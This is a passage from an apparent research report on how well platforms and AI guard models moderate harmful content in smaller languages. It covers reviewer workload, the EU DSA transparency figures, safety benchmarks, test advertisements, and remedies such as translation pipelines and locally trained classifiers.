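| Illustration | Stronger ranking | Weaker ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One million posts a day | 32 | 100 |
| A second million with the same mix | 64 | 200 |
| A second million, all acceptable | 63 | 199 |
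| Only 2,900 more posts, all hateful | 33 | 101 |

A thousand reviews a day is a generous assumption. The audit assumes three readers per post and 800 readings a day, which would change the first row to 120 and 375.

If the volume doubles and the platform hires nobody, both teams get only half as far down their lists, to the top 1.6% and the top 5%. They would find between 25% and 50% of the hate. The share they find falls by at most half because the highest-scoring posts contain the most hate. The number of hateful posts that nobody reads at least doubles, from 1,450 to 2,900 or more.

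This would happen in both languages, so extra volume alone does not widen the gap between them in percentage terms. The gap widens if the platform hires the 32 extra moderators for the first language but not the 100 for the second.

Wages may not be what keeps platforms from hiring Arabic moderators. The audit priced English-language moderation at $20 an hour and Arabic moderation, based on prices in Egypt, at $4.53. At those rates, 32 English-language positions would cost about $1.9 million a year and 100 Arabic ones about $1.3 million. If a platform hires only English-language moderators, the reason is more likely to be advertising revenue or difficulty finding 100 suitable Arabic moderators.

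The last two rows of the table are less intuitive. Fewer than 5% of the posts the first team reads are hateful, so its workload depends almost entirely on how many acceptable posts get high scores. A million new acceptable posts would nearly double the work. If the amount of hate doubled instead, the team would need only one or two more moderators to still find half of it, but twice as many hateful posts would escape review.

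Harmless AI text probably gets lower hate scores than harmless human text, because swearing causes many of the false alarms and AI-written text such as product descriptions rarely contains any. But a poor classifier can also give high scores to polite phrases. In *NaijaHate*, one trained on American posts did this with a Hausa greeting. If such errors are common, the same quantity of harmless AI text would overwhelm the Hausa moderation queue while barely affecting the English one. Cheap generation would then widen the gap even if nobody used it to spread hate. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would only require running ordinary AI text in both languages through a classifier.

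Hateful AI text could also score lower than the hate people write, because a model can easily express contempt without using slurs. Sabadin and colleagues found that guard models missed far more of this kind of hate in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script than in English. Reviewers who start with the highest-scoring text would then never reach it.

### When software makes the decisions

The illustration also assumes that a person reads every post before the platform acts. A platform that lets a model decide, as Meta increasingly does, can buy more computing power as volume grows. The share of hateful posts it catches then stays the same and is limited by the model's error rates.

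Errors still grow with volume. At two million posts a day, the two invented classifiers from the earlier precision example would flag about 20,000 and 60,000 acceptable posts. If the platform removed everything flagged and one in ten of those mistaken removals were appealed, it would have about 2,000 appeals a day in one language and 6,000 in the other. If people decide appeals, the shortage of reviewers returns at that stage.

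Tonneau and colleagues argue against removing people from moderation because they expect that would leave more hate online and take down more legitimate speech. Their test of GPT-5.1 supports this, but they gave the model only the text of each tweet and a short, general definition of hate. A company could train a newer model on its own rules and show it the whole conversation. That might reduce errors a lot in English but much less in Tigrinya, where the company has few past moderation decisions to train it on.

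### Accounts and files

Platforms can also catch some abuse without interpreting the words. In the audit, Twitter did much better on scams and sexual content than on hate. About 56% of scam tweets and 50% of sexual ones were gone after five months, mostly because Twitter had suspended the accounts behind them.

Removals of sexual content did not follow the usual ranking of languages. The rate was highest in Turkish, at 72%, even though Turkish had the worst hate speech classifier of the eight languages. It was 59% in Arabic, 30% in English and 20% in Spanish. Most of these tweets carried no sensitive-media flag, so image recognition doesn't explain the result.

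One explanation is that Twitter acted on how the accounts behaved. Among users who had posted scams or sexual content, those Twitter suspended had newer accounts and a median of 22 followers, compared with 630 for the rest. Software can use such signals in any language. But differences in followers, posting rates and similar account features accounted for only about a quarter of the gap between these tweets and ordinary ones.

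AI-generated text gives a network of fake accounts only limited help. A language model can write a differently worded Hausa post for each account, which defeats software that looks for near-copies, but it doesn't make the accounts older or give them real followers. Behavioural signals like these are much less useful when a real person with an old account posts an AI-written insult.

File matching also works in any language, but it can find copies of a fake recording only after someone has ruled on the original. A propagandist can now generate a hundred different clips instead of copying one.

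### How much of it people see

Nobody reads twice as many posts because a platform has twice as many. Tonneau and colleagues estimated a typical user's exposure as

hateful posts seen per day = prevalence × posts read per day.

If 0.29% of tweets are hateful, a user who reads 200 tweets a day in the order they appear would see about four hateful tweets a week. This number doesn't depend on the total volume of tweets, so if AI doubles the volume and leaves the mix unchanged, the user would still see four before any moderation. If moderators had been removing half of the hateful tweets in time, the user would have seen about two a week before the doubling and would see between two and three after it.

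Most posts also get little attention. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets in the audit had no likes, replies or shares after ten minutes, while the most popular 11% received 80% of the engagement. If AI posts follow the same pattern, reviewers could ignore most of them and concentrate on the few that spread. But some posts spread slowly at first, and a network of fake accounts can supply early likes.

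Smaller languages are more exposed because a campaign needs fewer posts to change the mix of content. *HateDay*'s figures imply about 51 million original tweets a day in English and 193,000 from Kenya. At the prices given earlier, 50,000 AI-written English tweets would cost about $25 and equal 0.1% of a day's English tweets, but about a quarter of Kenya's. The Kenyan total leaves out users whose location the researchers couldn't identify (about three-quarters of users overall), so the true share may be nearer 6 or 7%, which is still more than 60 times the share of all English tweets.

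Kenyan Twitter is mostly in English, so this comparison illustrates audience size, not language difficulty. In a language with only a few thousand posts a day, 50,000 new ones would outnumber everything else. Whether anyone saw them would depend on the platform's recommendations and on how much other content was available in that language.

### The case that supply matters little

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. False stories were already free and plentiful, and most went unread. A small, active minority does most of the reading, because of low trust in institutions or strong partisanship rather than better access to falsehoods. AI increases the supply of false stories, but not the demand for them or the time people have to read.

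They make similar points about quality and targeting. Propagandists could already fake convincing photos with ordinary editing software, and better fakes make little difference to people who get their news from a few mainstream outlets. AI can also improve reliable journalism. Because reliable news is so much more common than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to benefit more overall. AI also doesn't remove the cost of reaching people, which they consider the bottleneck.

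Facebook's failure in Myanmar fits this argument, since people there wrote plenty of hate speech without AI.

But the argument depends on conditions that smaller languages may not meet. In 2015, a foreign group that wanted to publish large amounts of propaganda in Tigrinya had to find people who could write the language. This limited how much outsiders could produce, but it didn't limit local propagandists. Readers may also have only a few reliable outlets in their own language. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies and that AI could do more harm, or more good, elsewhere. They also write about what people believe, while scams can do harm without changing anyone's political views.

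### Evidence since 2023

Evidence from elections has so far mostly supported the sceptics. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed AI. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* says that the alarm before that year's US election rested on very little evidence, although its title describes researchers as "still working in the dark".

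Music is an example of AI content that is produced in bulk but has a small audience. Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* reports that AI tracks made up 44% of uploads to the streaming service Deezer in April 2026 but only 1 to 3% of streams, and that Deezer classed 85% of those streams as fraudulent. However, Deezer detects AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which may explain their low share of streams. A platform that can't recognise AI text in Hausa couldn't filter its recommendations in the same way.

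AI text is most common on the websites that the fewest other sites link to. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites in August 2026, compared with 11.6% on the most-linked. Links are only a rough guide to readership, but the pattern suggests that a lot of AI text has a small audience.

The same study found that in August 2026, 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI text, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. The difference was less than one percentage point in early 2023 and has grown since. This complicates the idea that cheap generation affects smaller languages most, because AI text has so far increased most in the language with the best oversight. However, the non-English group combines German and Japanese with Hausa, so its average could hide a much steeper rise in a few small languages.

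The best evidence against the sceptics concerns images and video. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers over 150,000 posts with images or videos for which volunteers on X had proposed notes. It sorts the media into genuine media with a false description, edited media and AI-generated media. AI-generated media became more common over time, often after the release of a new image or video model.

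AI images were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of image posts as among all image posts in the collection, and the figure for AI videos was 1.25. AI images took a median of 11.7 hours to get a first note, compared with 9.4 hours for genuine images with false descriptions. But raters settled on a verdict more often for AI videos (36%) than for the other posts (about 30%). The software detectors that the researchers tested became less accurate as image generators improved.

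This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI content mostly goes unseen. But the collection includes only posts that a volunteer noticed and thought misleading, so it omits AI posts that nobody looked at. It also can't show that people now see more misleading content in total, because an AI image may replace an old photo with a false caption. Genuine media with false descriptions still made up 60% of the image posts and 76% of the videos. Chrysidis and colleagues don't compare languages. If detectors are falling behind everywhere, moderation depends more on people who can check a picture against local knowledge, and small languages have the fewest of them.

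### Has anyone measured the gap widening?

Measuring this would require tracking the amount of AI content and the quality of moderation in the same languages over several years. No published study appears to do so. Tonneau and colleagues measured moderation at one point in time, and Chrysidis and colleagues followed AI content over several years without separating languages. Few studies have estimated even the amount of AI text on social media, according to *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which cites one that put it at about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024.

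The Twitter audit would make a good baseline because its tweets predate ChatGPT. But it relied on access to public data that outside researchers had before Elon Musk bought the company, and they can no longer collect a full day of tweets the same way to see what has changed.

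## How is the gap measured, and what do the measures miss?

Researchers have built many tests for safety classifiers, and the EU now makes platforms publish accuracy figures by language. Neither the tests nor the figures show how much harmful content a platform misses in a language such as Hausa. The tests seldom use a representative sample of ordinary posts. The figures cover only the EU's official languages, and companies seem to calculate them in very different ways. Campaign groups have shown more directly that platforms miss harmful content by submitting hateful advertisements, but only a few dozen at a time.

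### What safety benchmarks test

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 27 safety benchmarks and, for comparison, ten benchmarks of general language ability. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus mainly on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten ability benchmarks. Researchers evidently know how to collect text in these languages but have done so less often to test safety.

Native speakers supplied all the text in eight of the 37. Two consist entirely of translations from English, two are entirely synthetic, and the other 25 mix sources. Translation is a particular problem for safety tests because the software may refuse to translate unsafe material or may change it. SafetyBench first used ChatGPT to translate unsafe answers, but it refused some and altered others. SafetyBench then switched to Baidu's translator but still had to drop a category of politically sensitive questions because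 the right answers differed between Chinese and English.

LinguaSafe cut the error rate in its Bengali translations from 71% to 12% by having a language model adapt them and people correct them. But the process still started mainly from English material and used Western categories of harm.

Mustafa and Wu scored every benchmark on up to nine dimensions, each from 0 to 2. Three concern language: whether native speakers wrote the text, whether it includes dialects and code-switching, and how the developers dealt with scarce data. Three concern culture: adaptation to local life, local categories of harm, and community involvement in the work. The last three are whether the developers report results for each language, measure false positives, and test under realistic conditions.

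The 27 safety benchmarks scored highest on reporting by language, with an average of 1.44, and lowest on dialects and code-switching, where the average was 0.44 and 18 scored zero. Only one, S-Eval, had been used in a company's live operations.

Seven of the safety benchmarks don't measure false positives, and only five measure them systematically. CSRT, one of the five, tested a type of filter that some chatbots use to block any text a model rates as statistically unusual, on the theory that attacks look odd. The filters blocked 87% of harmless questions in Bengali and 98% of harmless questions that mixed languages. They would have scored very well on a benchmark made up only of harmful prompts.

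RabakBench, which covers Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil as people use them in Singapore, tied for the highest total, 14 out of 18. Its developers used language models to label the text, checked the models against human judgement, and tested 13 moderation tools. WildGuard, a guard model developed for English, had an F1 score of 79 in Singlish and 2 in Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 67 in Singlish and 0.06 in Chinese. A score that close to zero suggests the tool flagged almost nothing in Chinese, which an average across the four languages would have hidden.

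But even separate scores can mislead if the tests are not equally hard. In a series of hate speech competitions called HASOC, the best system scored 85 in Bodo and 81 in English, although Bodo has far less text. The Bodo test was easier. Its annotators agreed much more, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.37 for English.

Benchmarks that draw on the most local knowledge tend to be the least useful for choosing a moderation tool. Thirty Bengali speakers wrote the 3,000 items in BengaliMoralBench, some of which require knowing the difference between zakat, the alms Islam requires, and voluntary charity. It scored full marks for culture but one point out of six for reporting and practical use. CultureGuard, which has 386,000 samples adapted and translated by machine, scored one point for culture and four for reporting and practical use.

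Mustafa and Wu propose six principles for better benchmarks. Developers should include a minimum amount of text by native speakers and disclose where the rest came from. They should publish results for every language and define categories of harm with people who know the place. They should measure false positives as well as missed harm, treat dialects and code-switching as a core part of the test, and try to reproduce the conditions on a real platform. The principles are sensible, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that better benchmarks lead to better moderation.

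The scores are not very reliable. Mustafa scored all 37 benchmarks, and Wu independently rescored 12 of them from summaries of the papers. They gave the same score only 51% of the time. They were within one point of each other 92% of the time, but two people choosing at random on a three-point scale would be that close 78% of the time. Agreement was especially poor on whether the text came from native speakers and on whether the test covered dialects, two of the review's main concerns. The researchers then settled their 48 disagreements and sharpened the definitions, but they did not measure agreement again. A difference of a point or two between benchmarks therefore means little. The finding that only seven safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on these scores.

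### What Meta's error rates by language mean

The DSA is the main source of figures about the platforms' own systems, which benchmarks such as *UbuntuGuard* can't test. Before the common template, each company chose its own indicator of accuracy. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) uses the "automation overturn rate", the share of automated removals that Meta later reversed. The table gives the rates for nine of the 24 languages in the first half of 2025.

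| Language | Automated removals later restored |
|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| German | 18.5% |
| English | 10.7% |
| Latvian | 10.2% |
| Estonian | 6.4% |
| Irish | 6.3% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% |

Maltese fits the expected pattern, with a rate more than twice that of English, but the rest of the table does not. Taken at face value, the figures would mean that Facebook's software is about four times as reliable in Slovenian as in Italian.

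That might be true, but the overturn rate depends on two things. If Meta restores only posts that it removed by mistake, then

overturn rate = share of removals that were wrong × share of wrongful removals that Meta restored.

If 20% of removals are wrong in each of two languages, and Meta restores half of the wrongly removed posts in one language but a quarter in the other, the overturn rates are 10% and 5%. The language with the worse appeals process then appears to have fewer wrong removals. This may have happened with Irish. According to INACH, Meta's report for the previous half-year listed reviewers for 23 official EU languages but none for Irish, so it isn't clear who would have recognised a mistake in an Irish post.

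Differences in what people post could also affect the rates. Across the EU, about 55% of appeals against Facebook's removals for nudity succeeded, compared with 12% for hateful conduct. A language in which Facebook removes a lot of nudity could therefore have a high overturn rate even if the hate speech classifier works well in that language. Meta doesn't give the number of removals for each language, so the Maltese figure may be based on very few posts.

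Meta describes the overturn rate as only a rough guide, since some restored posts did break the rules and some mistakes never get corrected. The rate also doesn't count harmful posts that the software missed. If Facebook's software correctly removed one threat in Latvian and left up a thousand others, its overturn rate would be zero.

### Accuracy, precision and recall in the new reports

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common template in which platforms must now report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation, both overall and for each official EU language. The largest platforms must publish these figures within two months of the end of each half-year and keep them public for five years. This should eventually let researchers see whether the gap between languages is growing.

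In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the European Commission welcomed the first round of these reports in March as a way to compare platforms. Trujillo and colleagues audited that round for eight social media platforms and found them still difficult to compare. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave neither. (The audit is inconsistent about LinkedIn, which it also describes as reporting by country.) A figure for Belgium combines Dutch, French and German, and one for Latvia includes posts in Russian.

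The overall figures have a deeper problem. If accuracy, precision and recall all come from the same set of test items, they determine what share of those items broke the rules:

share that broke the rules = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision].

The numerator is the error rate, and the denominator is the number of errors per rule-breaking item, with misses first and then false alarms. The table applies this formula to the figures Trujillo and colleagues collected for the second half of 2025.

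| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| YouTube (without ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145% |

Snapchat's result is impossible, so its three figures must come from different sets of items or be averages of several tests. The same could be true of other platforms, which would make their results in the last column unreliable too. But the results differ so much that the companies are almost certainly not measuring the same thing.

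Facebook's and YouTube's figures look as if they came from a sample of all posts, few of which break the rules. TikTok's look more like they came from a check of videos that people or software had already flagged. Such a check would miss any violation that was never flagged, so TikTok's recall of 94% may be a poor measure of how much harm it misses. Facebook's recall of 52% may be more informative, even though it looks much worse.

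YouTube's software appears to catch only about three in every 2,000 violations, a measure called recall, although the company reports recall of nearly 100% for ads. The software's 98.9% accuracy is not reassuring, because apparently only about 1% of the items broke the rules.

Facebook's reported precision may also be less reliable than it looks. Meta reported that it had restored 4.1% of everything its software removed on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025. The remaining share, about 96%, matches the precision Facebook reported for the next half-year. This could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, Meta is counting every removal it did not reverse as correct, and a language whose speakers rarely appeal would appear to have excellent precision.

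The rules for sorting posts by language create another difficulty. According to *User languages and the Digital Services Act*, a blog post by Checkstep, which sells moderation software, the EU's instructions assign a post to the language of the part that breaks the rules. If a German video has English subtitles and only the subtitles are hateful, it counts as English. If the speech and subtitles are equally hateful, it counts under both languages, and if only the images break the rules, it counts under neither. These rules are reasonable, but they require software that can identify languages reliably, even in posts that are short or mix languages.

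Outsiders can't easily check the figures. Platforms also have to send a record of each decision to a public database, and Trujillo and colleagues compared its 630 million entries for the half-year with the reports. For Facebook and Instagram, the two sources roughly matched. YouTube reported about 30 million removals and other actions against users' content on its own initiative, but the database contained about 170,000. X reported 388,095 actions in response to notices of illegal content but marked none of its database entries that way. X also reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

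Even a complete database wouldn't reveal the gap between languages. *Trading nuance for scale?* points out that the DSA does not require platforms to record the language of the content they moderate.

### Test advertisements

Campaign groups also test platforms from outside by submitting ads that plainly break the rules. If the platform approves an ad, they withdraw it before anyone sees it. In March 2022, Global Witness, which has run many of these tests, submitted eight ads in Burmese to Facebook containing real examples of hate speech against the Rohingya. Facebook approved all eight. In June, Global Witness and the legal nonprofit Foxglove submitted 12 ads in Amharic that attacked Ethiopian ethnic groups, and Facebook approved all 12.

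Meta replied that it should not have approved the Amharic ads. It said it had added staff with local expertise and improved its ability to catch hate speech in Amharic. Global Witness then submitted two more ads, and Facebook approved both.

These numbers are small but informative. If Facebook's checks had caught even a quarter of such ads, it would have approved 12 in a row only about 3% of the time. The tests in Burmese and Amharic can't show whether Facebook would have rejected the same ads in English.

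Two later tests did include English. Before Kenya's 2022 election, Global Witness and Foxglove submitted hateful ads to Facebook in Swahili and English. Facebook approved the Swahili ads. It rejected the English ones for breaking its rules on grammar and profanity, then approved them after the groups made small corrections. Meta said it had taken extensive steps to catch hate speech in Kenya but that people and machines make mistakes.

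In 2024, Global Witness and the digital rights group Access Now submitted 48 ads in English, Hindi and Telugu to YouTube, all containing false claims about voting in India. YouTube approved every one. Google replied that none of the ads had run and that later checks could still have blocked them. The groups had withdrawn the ads, so their test could not show whether those checks would have done so.

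In both tests the platform eventually approved the English ads as well, so the tests are good evidence that ad checks were weak but much weaker evidence of a gap between languages. The Kenyan result does suggest one difference, because Facebook's software flagged the English ads, though for the wrong reason, and did not flag the Swahili ones.

These tests also reveal little about human reviewers, since Meta checks ads mainly with software. And because the groups submit only ads that break the rules, a platform could pass by rejecting every ad in Amharic. The groups could detect this with little extra work by adding harmless ads to each test.

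A related method in the EU uses real posts. Under a voluntary code on hate speech, expert outside organisations report posts to platforms, which are supposed to review the reports within 24 hours, according to the European Commission's *First results published under revised Code of Conduct*. This can show how well a platform responds to expert reports, but not how often it finds hate speech on its own.

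### Proposed measures of language equity

Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), who have both worked in trust and safety, propose measures that a platform could apply to itself in *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*. They object to the usual practice of investing where the most users are. They would give priority to communities that are especially vulnerable, for example because of conflict or a very young population, and that rely heavily on a platform whose tools serve them badly. They write this as risk = *f*(vulnerability, service impact) but don't specify the function, so two companies could follow it and choose different languages.

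Their simplest measure of performance is F1 parity, a classifier's F1 score in one language divided by its score in English. In Abdullahi and colleagues' tests with everything translated into African languages, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 78.3, compared with 97.3 in English, a parity of 0.80. PolyGuard scored 60.9, compared with 58.3 in English, a parity of 1.04. PolyGuard is fairer by this measure, though it is much worse in both English and the African languages, so a platform would also need to set a minimum F1 score.

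Their second measure, the equalised odds ratio, accounts for both kinds of error by comparing two rates across languages: the share of harmful posts that the classifier catches and the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags. For each rate, it divides the lower value by the higher, then keeps the smaller of the two ratios. A score of 1 means that both rates are the same across languages.

In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, Qwen3Guard caught 91% of hateful sentences in English and 23% in Hindi written in Latin script, a ratio of 0.25. It wrongly flagged 26% of harmless sentences in English and 20% in Hindi, a ratio of 0.77. The equalised odds ratio is the smaller of the two, 0.25. It reflects the large gap in missed hate, but it doesn't show which language did worse or which type of error caused the low score.

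Mukherjee and Mathew also suggest comparing how often appeals succeed in different languages. These rates would be hard to interpret, because an appeal can fail when the original decision was right or when the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistake. Mukherjee and Mathew note that speakers of smaller languages may also be less aware that they can appeal. A better test would be to have independent speakers of each language review a random sample of removals, whether or not anyone appealed.

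Other proposals are to track wrongful removals caused by slang or code-switching, whether users get an explanation in their own language, and how many people leave because they feel unsafe. Most of these measures require data that only the platform has. The proposals are a useful list of what to ask for, but no platform appears to have published a full set of results.

### What is missing outside the EU

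For languages other than the EU's official ones, platforms still appear to publish no precision or recall figures and few staff counts. This lack of data also affects people in the EU who post in Arabic, Turkish or Russian. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* lists reports the company publishes under laws in India, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan and Türkiye, but its descriptions of them don't mention accuracy by language.

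The 2022 Twitter audit, which used a representative sample, is the best model for filling this gap. Repeating it in a smaller language would be manageable. If 0.29% of posts were hateful, as in that audit, finding 100 hateful posts would mean labelling about 34,500. If three people read each post, at 100 posts an hour each, the labelling would take a little over 1,000 hours in total, or about six months for one full-time person. A platform could easily pay for this. Outside researchers might find the money too, but they would first need a random sample of posts from the platform.

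## Which technical remedies have been tried, and how well did they work?

Classifiers have improved most when developers trained them on local posts. Where nobody has collected and labeled such posts, a platform can translate posts into English or give a large language model a written policy to apply. Both work fairly well in some languages and badly in others. Most published scores come from each remedy's own developers, and many tests use machine-translated or synthetic text.

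### Translating posts into English

A platform with no labelled posts in a language can translate each new post into English and run an English classifier on the result. In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with classifiers that work in the original language, using posts in 17 languages that were all written and labelled by people. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic post higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

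The best translation pipeline outperformed the best classifier that had not been trained on the same kind of posts in 13 of the 16 languages where the two could be compared. Translation raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.85 in Ukrainian and from 0.75 to 0.96 in Turkish.

But four of translation's 13 wins mean very little, because its scores in those languages (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) were only 0.44 to 0.49, which is worse than guessing. Both approaches also scored below 0.5 in Hebrew and Hindi. The five Indian languages all come from one dataset, so the low scores may be due to problems with its labels or with how the researchers used them. Without these six languages, translation won in nine of ten, losing only in Arabic. Even Thai, the smallest of the nine, has about 36 million documents in FineWeb2.

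The best evidence for a language with little text comes from Amharic, which has 280,000 documents. Translation scored 0.99 on Amharic, compared with 0.88 for a classifier trained on the same kind of posts. The 0.99 score would make Amharic the easiest language in the study, so someone should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result.

Translation helped more in languages with more text and better translation software. Bell and colleagues warn that it could therefore widen the gap between languages. Translation also can't reveal code words like *sipangwi*.

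Language models trained to be safe sometimes refuse to translate toxic text, so the English classifier scores the refusal instead of a translation. Llama 3.1 refused most often in Thai and hardly ever in Amharic, Tamil or Telugu. Extra training on translation examples reduced refusals in every language. Annotators checked a sample of texts that the original model had apparently refused and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. However, the retraining improved toxicity detection in only 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text. A platform could instead treat a refusal as a warning and send the post to a human reviewer.

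The researchers also used Llama 3.1 to classify posts directly. In six of seven lower-resource languages, it did worse than translating the posts and then running an ordinary classifier. The model dates from 2024 and has only 8 billion parameters, so the strongest models of late 2026 might well reverse that result.

### Training on a few languages and applying the result to many

CREST is a guard model from Bansal and Mishra of the security company Repello AI. They trained it in 13 languages and say that it supports 100. It builds on XLM-R, an older open model pre-trained on text in those 100 languages, and relies on cross-lingual transfer for the other 87. They built it in five steps:

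1. They translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages, so that every language had the same content.
2. They ran each translation through XLM-R and averaged the numbers that represent it, first over each sentence and then over all the sentences in a language. This gave every language a single position.
3. They grouped the languages with k-means. This method assigns each language to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. They ended up with eight groups.
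4. They chose one or two languages with plenty of data from each group. The 13 were Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Filipino, Finnish, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Tamil and Vietnamese.
5. They translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 languages and trained XLM-R on all of them to separate safe text from unsafe text.

The larger version has about 0.5 billion parameters. On six English safety tests and their translations, its average F1 score was 86.3 in English and ranged from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese across 11 languages missing from its safety training. It scored 83.9 in Hausa and 84.1 in Sinhala.

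These small gaps are less impressive than they look. Three of the six tests contain only harmful requests, so a program that flagged everything would score 100 on them. The same program would score about 67 on a fourth test, JBB-Behaviors, which has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. CREST scored 78 on that test in English but only 71 in Hausa and 69 in Thai.

Machine translation also produced the training data and the non-English tests. A Hausa test item is an English request translated into Hausa, without the slang or local references of a real post. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge this limit. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test that reflects local norms, the larger version scored 57 and the smaller one 69, while DuoGuard, another small guard model, scored 77.

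The choice of training languages seems to matter only moderately. A model trained on Hindi alone averaged 86.3 in six languages from the Indian group, compared with 82.7 for one trained on Chinese alone. In six East and Southeast Asian languages, the model trained on Chinese scored higher by less than a point. Training on both languages gave the best results in both groups. A comparison with 13 languages picked at random would show how much the grouping contributes.

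CREST takes little compute to run, and its developers report that it is more than ten times as fast as large guard models. They have released the smaller version but not the larger one. CREST covers 100 languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Somali but not Quechua, Tigrinya or Twi, which were not in XLM-R's training data.

### Building a classifier for one place

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, built for text in Singapore, where people often mix English, Chinese and Malay in one sentence. An OpenAI model first turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. A very small network then uses the embedding to score the text for six types of harm and for whether it is unsafe overall.

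Only the small network needs training, which takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. In a pilot test, adapting Llama Guard 3 took 16 hours on a data-centre chip. This larger model scored about the same on the team's own test and 4 points higher on Singlish.

The training set has 26,207 texts, including 20,333 comments from Singaporean forums. The team labelled the texts with the three language models whose labels best matched those of six people, and dropped any text for which the three models' labels did not all match.

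The local comments made by far the most difference. A version trained only on them had an average F1 score of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for one trained only on public English datasets. Training on both raised the score only to 81.5.

On RabakBench, LionGuard 2 scored 88 in Singlish, compared with 64 for OpenAI's moderation service. Thian, in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*, gives its scores as 88 in Chinese and 78 in Malay. LionGuard 2 scored only 67 in Tamil, behind Google's Model Armor at 73. Some of LionGuard 2's developers also built RabakBench, and both use the same categories of harm, which probably helps LionGuard 2's scores.

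The Tamil result suggests that translated training data can make a model worse. A version trained only on Singlish comments scored 51 on RabakBench's Tamil items. When the team added machine translations of those comments into Malay and Tamil, the score fell to 23. After reading some of the translations, they suspected that GPT-4o-mini had lost the toxicity or got the context wrong. CREST showed no such drop with its translated training data, perhaps because its developers used better translators, or because its tests contain the same translation errors, which would hide the damage.

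LionGuard 2 is in use on a Singapore government platform, where agencies can add it to chatbots and other text services. At the reported speed of 300 tokens per second on one processor, a million 50-token posts would take about two days, though batch processing would be faster. The classifier depends on OpenAI's embeddings, and the team would have to retrain it if OpenAI changed them. On its *LionGuard* page, GovTech Singapore now also offers a version that uses Google's Gemini embeddings and a lighter one that uses an open Google model.

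Local training has also worked elsewhere, including for the Indian guard model in *IndicGuard* and the small model that outscored GPT-4o on African tweets. But a local classifier may not work well even in neighbouring countries. On prompts about Southeast Asian taboos in the region's languages, LionGuard 2 scored 42 out of 100 for area under the precision-recall curve, well below several general guard models.

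### Giving the model a policy at run time

Most guard models learn fixed categories of harm in training. Others, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, take a written policy along with each item. Moderators in Kenya could have added *sipangwi* to such a policy as soon as they noticed its new meaning, without retraining the model.

Abdullahi and colleagues found that gpt-oss-safeguard was less accurate in African languages, and that translating the policy reduced its accuracy further. This suggests keeping the policy in English but quoting local slurs and code words in the original language.

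Evidence from a related task suggests that lists of terms in the local language can help. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that stops employees from sending confidential material to AI coding assistants. About a third of its 2,000 synthetic test prompts were in Korean, and the most effective change was adding a rule that listed Korean terms marking restricted material. Plenty of Korean text is available, so if a model needs such a list in Korean, it probably needs one even more in Tigrinya.

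A stronger general-purpose model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *SingGuard* reports that GPT-5.1 had 97% precision but only 45% recall on one multilingual set of toxic prompts, so it missed more than half of them.

Models that can follow arbitrary policies are also expensive to run, because they tend to be large and have to reprocess the policy with every post. *BabelSafe* (2026) proposes a smaller model for this purpose, along with a benchmark built from regional AI regulations in their original languages.

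Hartmann and colleagues also object that a run-time policy leaves the definition of harm to whoever writes the prompt, and that few people carefully record changes to prompts. A platform could quietly narrow its definition of hate speech in one language, and outsiders would see only that removals had fallen.

### Generating training data

Language models can also write the missing examples. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) did this for English and seven Southeast Asian languages. One model wrote instructions for a given country and topic, such as food, festivals or politics. Another followed them to write prompts in the voice of a local person, and four models wrote replies.

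To label each item, they had a model judge it ten times on a five-step scale from safe to harmful. The harm score is

*h* = Σ *s* × *P*(*s*),

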